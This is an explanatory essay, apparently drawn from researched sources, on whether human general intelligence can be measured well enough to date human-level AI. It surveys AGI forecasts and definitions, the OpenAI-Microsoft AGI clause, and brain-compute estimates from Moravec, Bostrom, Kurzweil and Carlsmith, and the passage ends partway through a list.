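# Can human general intelligence be measured well enough to tell when machines match it?

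## What is being asked, and why does it matter how intelligence is measured?

Human-level artificial intelligence is a hypothetical technology that could do many kinds of mental work as well as people do. Many researchers and companies call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People have been predicting when it will arrive for decades, and such predictions require a way to measure intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power and asked when computers would have as much. Others have used tests of mental ability, including IQ tests. Critics object that neither approach measures human intelligence in a form that a machine could match, and some doubt that there is any single thing to measure.

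Recent forecasts show the practical problem. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*. By July 2026 he was allowing up to five more years, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*. Whether the earlier forecast failed depends on which tasks count, because at the end of 2025 software beat nearly everybody at some mental tasks and lost to ordinary people at others. The two forecasts may also concern different events, since "any one human" is an individual and "human intelligence" could mean that of the whole species.

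Forecasters who name the same year for the arrival of human-level AI may be predicting different events. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and at 2028 or 2029 in October 2026. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, spoke in January 2025 of AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) compares the two forecasts and warns that their definitions differ. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes two other milestones, AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do every digital task.

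To predict that machines will match people by a given year, a forecaster needs a scale that can measure both. The forecaster also needs to know where people fall on that scale and how fast machines are improving on it.

### The terms

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many kinds of mental task rather than just one. A pocket calculator, for example, far outdoes people at arithmetic but is much less capable than they are at higher mathematics, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton told Axios.

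A machine is human-level when it matches people in general intelligence, but this definition doesn't specify which people or which tasks. Matching an average adult is very different from matching a trained professional or the best living specialist in each field. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, compared the definitions in circulation and found little common ground on the tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 counting the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues, leaves out physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee, which no purely digital system can do however well it reasons.

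Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that more data will not settle such differences. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does, so whoever draws up the list of tasks also decides which abilities are worth having. Even if this argument is only partly right, "human-level" has no definite meaning until somebody names the people and the tasks.

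Nobody can measure general intelligence directly, so forecasters use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for it. A brain-based proxy is an estimate of the human brain's computing power, used as the level machines must reach. The usual unit is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Older authors use similar units, written "ops", "cps" or "MIPS". Because these estimates vary widely, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^12 and 10^15 FLOP/s are three orders of magnitude apart.

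A test-based proxy is a score on tests of mental ability. Its worth depends on its validity, which is whether the test measures what its users say it measures, for the purpose they use it for. For example, a spelling test may be a valid way to choose proofreaders but not surgeons.

### The sceptical argument

Put in steps, the case against dating human-level AI runs as follows.

1. To say when machines will match human general intelligence, one needs a measure that applies to both people and machines.
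2. Brain-based proxies fail, because nobody knows what to count in a brain and because computing power is not ability.
3. Test-based proxies fail, because psychologists built the tests to rank people.
4. No other measure does the job.

Therefore, dates for human-level AI are unfounded.

The conclusion is about whether a forecaster has grounds for a date, and a forecaster without them might still name the right year by luck. The argument also applies more widely than the people who use it sometimes notice. In the same week in 2024 that Musk made his prediction, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, said again that human-level AI was still far off. "Far off" is also a rough measurement, so if the argument succeeds, it counts against LeCun's forecast as much as Musk's.

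Premise 2 contains two objections, and either could hold without the other. Even if neuroscientists one day agreed on what to count, the gap between computing power and ability would remain. Vincent Müller refers to this gap in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, when he mentions "obvious weaknesses" in identifying intelligence with processing power. In the same passage, he credits Kurzweil with seeing how much people underestimate exponential growth.

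Premise 3 is an objection about validity. A test can sort human applicants very well and still give a machine a score with no clear meaning. Premise 4 covers all other measures, from job-based ones like Nilsson's to tests that nobody has devised yet. The weaker reading of it is that there is no other measure now, and the stronger is that there could not be one.

### A strong form and a weak form

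The weak form of the argument is that no present measure is good enough. Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, gave Axios a version of it, saying that there is no general test because there is no widely accepted definition of intelligence. Someone can hold this view and still hope for a better test next year.

The strong form of the objection is that there is no single quantity to measure, so better tests will not help. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, told Axios that intelligence "is not a one-dimensional quantity". He said that humans, fish, insects and bacteria are all intelligent along different axes, that an AI system would be one more dot in a space of many dimensions, and that it would be silly to ask whether one dot is smarter than another. Müller, in an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry,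 criticized Kurzweil and Bostrom for seeming to assume that intelligence has a single dimension.

Psychologists and philosophers have had this dispute before, over happiness, depression and the intensity of sensations. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, the philosopher Larroulet Philippi separates the same two complaints. The first is that a particular procedure, such as a life-satisfaction questionnaire, gives us no reason to think its numbers track amounts of happiness. The second, which the psychologist Edwin Boring named the "quantity objection" in 1921, is that happiness doesn't come in amounts at all. People often treat these as one complaint, but some versions of them conflict. For example, a critic who says that questionnaire scores are related to happiness logarithmically rather than linearly has to accept that happiness comes in amounts.

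The strong form itself can deny more or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a classification of scales by the psychologist S. S. Stevens that helps here:

- On an ordinal scale the numbers give only an order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5.
- On an interval scale equal steps mean equal differences. Celsius is one, though its zero is arbitrary, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30.
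- On a ratio scale, such as length in metres, "twice as much" has a meaning as well.

Intelligence might be like hardness, in that we can say which of two things has more of it, but not how much more. In Cho's many-dimensional space, two dots may not even have an overall order, because one can be higher on one axis and lower on another. The claim that machines have matched people is about order, so a trustworthy ranking would be enough to support it. A forecaster who uses past progress to estimate how many years remain also needs to know the size of each step.

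The history of temperature shows how a rough ranking can turn into a measurement. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker graduated his instruments by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in the lecture notes in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*). When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the boiling point of water in 1776, even the best thermometers disagreed about it by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, which draws on the work of the historian Hasok Chang. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at freezing and boiling can also disagree in between, and testing which liquid expands evenly is circular because it requires a thermometer one can already trust.

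In the nineteenth century the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress by asking a more modest question, namely which kind of thermometer agreed best with others of its own kind. Mercury thermometers made of different glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. This gave physicists a basis for further work, though it did not prove that the air thermometer was right. The theory of gases later supported the choice.

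Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that this history is a better model for mental attributes than formal theories of measurement are. The psychologist Joel Michell, whom Larroulet Philippi quotes, replies correctly that temperature's success does not carry over to every concept that comes in degrees. But the case of temperature does show that the lack of a good instrument today does not establish the strong form. Larroulet Philippi concludes that no version of the quantity objection obliges the optimists to give up, but that it is now up to them to deliver a measurement.

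### Three uses for a benchmark

How good a measure of intelligence has to be depends on its use. Forecasting when machines will match human general intelligence, recognising when they have, and writing a rule or contract that depends on the match require different kinds of precision.

The faster computing power grows, the less an error in the estimate for the brain changes the forecast date. Suppose, as Kurzweil did, that computing power doubles about every two years. A tenfold increase takes log₂(10), or about 3.3 doublings, which is 6.6 years. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten therefore moves the date by almost seven years, and one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves it by twenty. If computing power doubled every six months, the thousandfold error would move the date by only five years. So a crude estimate can give a usable date when growth is quick, provided that computing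 power is the right thing to measure. If it isn't, no such calculation limits the error.

Recognising that a machine has matched people only requires knowing whether it has passed a threshold, not how far it has to go or how fast it is improving. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Axios that the machine should have to beat people at completely new problems, without data from people who solved roughly the same ones. Hassabis has proposed the Einstein Test, in which a system trained on knowledge available up to 1911 must derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Examiners could apply either test to a finished system, but they couldn't use it to predict when a system would pass. The Einstein Test also sets an extreme standard for which people a machine must match. Almost no human could pass it, so a machine could fail and still match most people at most things.

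When money or liberty depends on a rule or contract, it has to produce a verdict that opponents will accept. The best-documented attempt to write such a test for AGI is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. For years it included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. The charter's phrase about economically valuable work was too vague to settle whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

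Accountants can work with a number like that far more easily than with the charter's wording, but it is a poor proxy for general intelligence. A firm might earn the sum from a narrow product, or build a human-level machine and give it away. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, after trying a definition, a sum of money and a panel, the companies settled on fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) stated that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. Willison took this to mean that the clause was dead.

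Legislators can sometimes write laws about AGI without defining it. A US defence law enacted on 18 December 2025 set up a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including AGI, but as Lawfare points out, the statute doesn't define the term. This does little harm there because the committee has to meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), whether or not anyone has built AGI.

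A ban allows no such leeway. Sanders and Casar's September 2026 bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw the development of AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), uses the phrase "most domains or tasks" to define superintelligence. A system could cover a broad range of tasks long before it covered most of them. Under either wording, a developer with a new model would need to know how many tasks are enough and whose performance sets the human standard.

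## How did Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil put a number on the brain?

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil published the best-known brain-based proxies between 1997 and 2005, and they reasoned in much the same way. Each chose one kind of event in the nervous system, such as detecting an edge in an image or passing a signal between two nerve cells, and estimated how many computer operations it was equivalent to. They then scaled that figure up to the whole brain and took the result as the computing power a machine would need for human performance. Their units vary, but the estimates are rough enough that all of them can be treated as FLOP/s.

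### Scaling up the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood the retina unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did similar work. His calculation has four steps.

1. The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals edges or movement in one patch of the image, so one image yields a million detections.
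2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second. That makes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions a second.

Step 4, where Moravec scaled by volume, is the doubtful one. He also gave neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 10^12 instructions a second instead of 10^14. His figure implies that the average neuron in the brain performs 1,000 instructions a second and the average neuron in the retina ten. That difference may be justified, since a neuron with long fibres and many connections takes up more room and may do more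 computing. But Moravec assumed without argument that computation is proportional to volume.

Moravec looked for support in chess. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS machine, which is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he took the near-equality of the two players as support for the retina estimate.

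This is weak support, because nobody had measured how efficiently a grandmaster's brain plays chess. If Moravec's estimate from the retina had been 10^15, he would have had to assume an efficiency of about one three-hundredth, which sounds no less plausible.

Moravec also checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS by comparing speed with memory. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which at that ratio matches his estimate. The match depends on the assumption of one byte per synapse, which Moravec introduced with the words "lets say".

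Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain's power. But he doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any human could do, so he asked when the same power would cost about $1,000. Individual AI programs at the time had about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, would take nearly 18 doublings. That would happen around 2016 if power doubled every twelve months, as Moravec saw in the late 1990s, or around 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, as in the 1980s. His own forecast was the 2020s, with enough power in home computers before 2030.

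### Counting signals

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, began with the whole brain and counted the signals passing through its synapses:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 ops. But the multiplication gives bits per second, and he didn't explain why handling one bit should take one operation.

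Bostrom treated 10^17 as close to an upper bound. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so many of the signals are redundant and a machine might do without them. He took Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound. He saw no reason to think that the retina is more redundant than the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which does most of the higher-level processing. If anything, he expected the retina to be less redundant, because evolution has probably optimised low-level tasks like finding edges more thoroughly than higher-level ones.

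Bostrom also described Moravec's method as multiplying the capacity of one neuron by the number of neurons. Given the neuron counts, that method would have given 10^12, so Bostrom's lower bound depends on a choice of scale that he did not discuss.

Bostrom did consider the objection that a neuron's response can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. Simulating the brain in steps of one millisecond instead of ten would take ten times as much computation and add three to five years to the later dates. He kept his estimate because he thought the other figures in it were too high.

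For the dates, he started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months:

| Brain estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 ops | 2015 | 2024 |

The dates in the lower row fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17 better than the rounded figure. All four dates are for the world's best supercomputers, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers had machines as fast. He concluded that the hardware would probably exist in the first quarter of the twenty-first century. But he thought Moore's law, the trend he was extrapolating, had little predictive power beyond about 2012, and both upper-bound dates fall after that.

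He himself pointed out a different weakness in the lower-bound dates. A machine with only 10^14 ops would have to use a shortcut to imitate groups of a thousand neurons. If engineers could discover such shortcuts only by first simulating a whole brain neuron by neuron, the shortcuts would come too late to help build the first human-level machine.

### Kurzweil's four numbers

Kurzweil has published several figures, for different purposes. The earliest, from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, is a count much like Bostrom's. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, set it out as follows:

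10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (cps)

Kurzweil's result is about a twelfth of Bostrom's unrounded product because he assumed a fifth as many connections, and 200 calculations a second at each where Bostrom had 500 bits a second. He called his inputs "conservatively high" and expected $1,000 to buy this much computing around 2023. His projection assumed that computing from 2000 onwards would use the simpler calculations of neural networks (programs loosely modelled on neurons), which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. By his own account, this assumption brought the date forward by about six years.

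In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) now preferred to scale up from brain regions whose function engineers had already imitated in software, as Moravec had done with the retina. He gave three examples.

| Region | Cost of imitating it | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-processing part of the retina | 10^9 cps | weight (× 75,000) | about 10^14 cps |
| Areas that locate sounds | 10^11 cps | share of the brain's neurons (× 1,000) | about 10^14 cps |
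| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, which helps control movement | 10^8 cps | number of neurons (× 10^7) | about 10^15 cps |

The retina figure is Moravec's, but uses weight instead of volume. The hearing figure comes from the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts, whose group wrote software that locates a sound by comparing when it reaches two sensors. The third figure comes from a simulation at the University of Texas.

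Kurzweil took the agreement between the three estimates as evidence that the range was about right. But they agree partly because he scaled the retina by weight and the other two regions by neurons. Scaling the retina by Moravec's neuron counts would give 10^12 and spread the estimates over three orders of magnitude instead of one. The hearing estimate is also closer to an upper limit than a best guess. The areas it covers hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, and a larger share would lower the multiplier and therefore the estimate.

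Kurzweil raised the result to 10^16 cps to be cautious, because efforts to work out the brain's methods were at an early stage. This is close to his 1999 number, but he reached it differently. In 1999 he had counted events at the connections between neurons, while in 2005 he took an estimate based on imitated brain regions and multiplied it by ten to a hundred.

Kurzweil's third figure, 10^19 cps, again uses the count of connections. It is an estimate for "uploading", or copying a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality into a computer, which might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He started with about 10^16 synaptic events a second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each, to capture the complicated ways a neuron combines its inputs. He regarded 10^19 as an upper bound and thought 10^14 to 10^16 would probably be enough to match what the brain does.

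Kurzweil projected from a chart of past progress that a personal computer would reach 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. He thought specialised chips, or the idle capacity of other computers on the internet, could bring that forward, so he estimated that $1,000 worth of hardware would reach that speed by about 2020.

### From 10^26 to 2045

Kurzweil's fourth figure, 10^26 cps, is for all of humanity. He used it to reach his best-known date, 2045, when he predicted the "Singularity" would occur, a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability as people merge with much more powerful machines. He expected human-level AI earlier. By 2029, he predicted, a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person.

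1. Ten billion people at 10^16 cps each make 10^26 cps.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps. The world will by then be spending about $10^12 a year on computing, which is 10^9 purchases of $1,000. Each year's new machines will therefore add at least 10^26 cps, as much as all living human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps. A year's spending will then buy 10^35, a billion times the human total.

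Kurzweil did not date the Singularity to the early 2030s, because he thought that matching humanity's computing power would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and finds it unclear why a billionfold lead should bring about the transformation when equality would not. The group also points out that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the existing population of brains, though it thinks this makes little difference in practice.

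The objection to the factor of a billion is sound, because it does not follow from the estimate for the brain, and a different factor would have given a different year.

Kurzweil's own figures are also looser than the single year suggests. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he fitted a curve to the computers of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

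log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The exponent grows exponentially, so computing power doubles faster and faster. The curve reaches 10^16 in 2023 but doesn't reach 10^26 until 2049. It gives about 10^24.4 for 2045, so a year's spending would then buy roughly 25 million times the human total rather than a billion times.

Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and that the amount was doubling about every sixteen months, compared with every year in the 2005 appendix. He also cut his figure for the brain from 10^16 to 10^14 cps. At a doubling every sixteen months, that hundredfold cut brings a hardware date forward by almost nine years, though the slower growth partly offsets this. To support the 2029 date, he also cited the progress of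 large language models and the forecasting site Metaculus, whose consensus had matched his date in May 2022.

### The software

None of the three thought that fast hardware would be enough. Moravec's 10^14 is for "very efficient programs" that imitate about a thousand neurons at a time, and he said that 1,000 instructions a second were probably too few to simulate a single real neuron. He expected such programs to learn most of their content, and thought they might be trained at a factory on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer. On this account, a computer that matches the brain could run a trained mind but still be too slow to train one in a reasonable time.

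Bostrom proposed copying the brain's basic principles. Besides hardware, this would require the right learning rules, a suitable initial network and rich sensory input. Cameras and microphones could provide the input, and he thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. The initial network worried him more, since human abilities might depend on a vast amount of inborn wiring.

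Bostrom replied that the cortex is flexible. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. He argued that neuroscientists therefore might not have to learn very much before engineers could begin, and his "wild guess" was that they would know enough by about 2012. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant to outline the case *for* early superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. All things considered, he gave it less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033.

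In his 2001 essay Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In *The Singularity*, on the website Edge, he said that whether the software would exist was more controversial than whether the hardware would. His 2005 book put the software about a decade after the hardware, so he predicted that $1,000 would buy hardware equivalent to a brain in 2020 and that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He expected researchers to work out the brain's methods region by region, because scanner resolution and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. AI Impacts replies that he never converted this progress into years of software development or compared it with hardware progress. Yearly doubling would soon bring scanners to any given resolution, but Kurzweil had no figure for how much understanding of the brain would be enough.

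## Why do estimates of the brain's computing power differ so widely?

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil put the computing power of one brain at between 10^14 and 10^19 operations a second. Other authors' estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s. Some of this spread comes from uncertainty about facts such as how often a neuron fires. Much of the rest arises because authors are answering different questions, since doing what a brain does may take far less computing than simulating its molecules.

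*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to perform any mental task that a human brain can, given the right software and enough memory. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast advanced AI. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of making the estimate.

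### Modelling the signals between cells

Carlsmith gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. He reasoned that what happens inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that got those signals right could leave out most of the chemistry inside the cell.

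The best-known signals are spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel from one neuron to its synapses with others. His estimate for them is

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike is enough if each spike is a single addition to the receiving neuron's voltage, while a hundred leaves room for more complicated effects. The model must also work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second or more, so this takes about as much computation as the synapses do. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, the range is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought that learning would need no more than a similar amount and guessed that the brain's other kinds of signalling would add little.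 Since he rounded heavily, his total is still 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The weakest assumption here is that a synapse needs no computation except when a spike arrives. If a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, even one FLOP per update would require between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second, which would raise the bottom of the range to its current top.

### Changing Bostrom's inputs

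Bostrom's 2.5 × 10^17 comes from the same kind of calculation and assumes 100 signals a second. Carlsmith thinks this rate is too high, mainly because spikes use so much energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that if neurons in the cortex averaged even 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. With one signal a second, Bostrom's estimate falls by a factor of 100, to 2.5 × 10^15.

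Bostrom in effect allowed five operations per signal. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 in his estimate of 10^19 operations per second, to cover processing in a neuron's branches, or dendrites. Using 1,000 instead of five would multiply any of Bostrom's estimates by 200.

| Signals a second | 5 operations per signal | 1,000 operations per signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^17 |
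| 0.1 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^16 |

The largest estimate in the table is 200,000 times the smallest. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that difference shifts the forecast date by 26 years. Two large changes in the assumptions can also nearly cancel out. Assuming one signal a second and 1,000 operations per signal gives a result only twice Bostrom's original, so anyone who saw just the two totals might think that the second confirmed the first.

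### Scaling up from one region

The functional method starts with a part of the brain that does a job software can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith objects that Moravec counted only the computation needed to detect edges and movement. The retina also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light.

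Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of the retinal cells that send signals to the brain, in salamanders in one study and in primates in another. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover the million such cells in a human retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But the computation per cell depends on how many cells share a network. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell when it predicts the handful of cells in a typical experiment, and would use about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell if it covered 2,500. Carlsmith used the lower figure, but admitted he had no clear way to choose.

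Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but perhaps a million times as many synapses. Depending on the basis for scaling, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, and the neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20. These estimates span eight orders of magnitude, even though the retina is the best-understood tissue in the nervous system. They also depend on the rest of the brain doing about as much computing per neuron, or per synapse, as the retina does. That is doubtful, because the retina is more specialised and probably changes less with experience.

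Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. He started with a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. At ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people can recognise them, the program needs 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into such sorting, and how much more computing a program would need to match people fully. He calls his values "very made-up", and they give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith compares estimating the share to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and there may be no true share to find.

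### Energy and communication

The limit method estimates an upper limit on the brain's computing power from its energy use. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary arithmetic step on eight-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply could therefore perform about 10^21 such steps a second.

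This limits the brain only if the brain's computing erases bits at a similar rate. In theory, a machine can carry out almost any computation while erasing very little, for example by keeping one of the two numbers it has just multiplied. Carlsmith doubts that the brain works this way because it wastes far too much energy, with a single spike in the cortex releasing at least ten billion times *kT*. He thinks the ceiling probably holds, judging from how brains work, though the laws of physics don't guarantee it.

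The communication method infers computing power from how fast the brain moves information, since extra processing is of little use if data can't reach it. Carlsmith says in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) that he only sketched this method and did not check the estimates. AI Impacts measured communication by how many links in a network a system can follow each second. It counted each spike through a synapse as one link, which gave about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second for the brain. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link per second, and at that ratio the brain would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

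Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, instead compared the brain with a single graphics chip, the V100, and judged the brain's communication to be no better than the chip's. That would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Both comparisons assume that the brain has the same ratio of communication to computing as a manufactured computer, but this ratio varies so much between computers that the two estimates differ by at least a factor of 100.

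After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. In his personal judgment, 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

### How much detail?

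Much larger numbers appear when the aim is to copy a brain in detail. In 2008 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg estimated the cost of emulating a brain, which means running a working copy of it on a computer. Carlsmith cites these figures from their table:

| What the emulation includes | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of whole populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| The chemicals of the cells' metabolism | 10^25 |
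| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The estimates span 28 orders of magnitude because each row of the table gives the computing power needed to simulate the brain at a different level of detail. One person could accept every figure. People disagree about which level is detailed enough to reproduce a brain's abilities. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus fell somewhere between spikes and metabolism, a range that still covers seven orders of magnitude. The attendees also probably weren't typical of neuroscientists.

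The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers reached 10^21 in 2015, and considered even that too low. He likened each neuron to a small neural network and multiplied:

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 steps a second × (10,000 synapses × 5) × (250 dendritic branches × 5) ≈ 10^21

Each 5 stands for the number of recent time steps that he thought still affected the result.

Multiplying synapses by branches overestimates the computation because it counts a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, though each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the results, so the operations for synapses and branches would be added, not multiplied. Carlsmith credits a similar argument to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. In Carlsmith's example, a simple model neuron that sums 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOPs, and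 dividing the inputs among ten branches raises the total only to 1,120.

The factors of five are also doubtful, because a program can track the past with a few running totals instead of comparing every recent step with every other. Removing those factors and replacing the 2.5 million pairs with 10,250 synapses and branches lowers Dettmers's product to about 1.8 × 10^17. These changes correct one calculation but don't provide a new estimate, since his other inputs may also be wrong.

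Amodei's argument applies less well to Carlsmith's own low estimates. Dettmers had already counted computation for every synapse at every time step, so including the dendritic branches adds little to his total. Carlsmith counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, and he concedes that his estimate could easily rise a hundredfold if a program also had to perform 100 dendritic calculations per neuron at every step.

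### Bricks and steel

Even if neuroscientists settled all these inputs, the brain's computing power might not be a single number. Carlsmith explains why with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge out of bricks, and the only existing bridge over the river is made of steel. By working out how many bricks can do the job of a given amount of steel, you might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough. But if someone asks how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to, you can't answer until they say what they want to know.

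Carlsmith separates four things that people could mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain:

- **Matching its performance by any method.** The brain is poor evidence for the smallest number that would do, because another method might need far less. The steel bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that 50,000 are too few.
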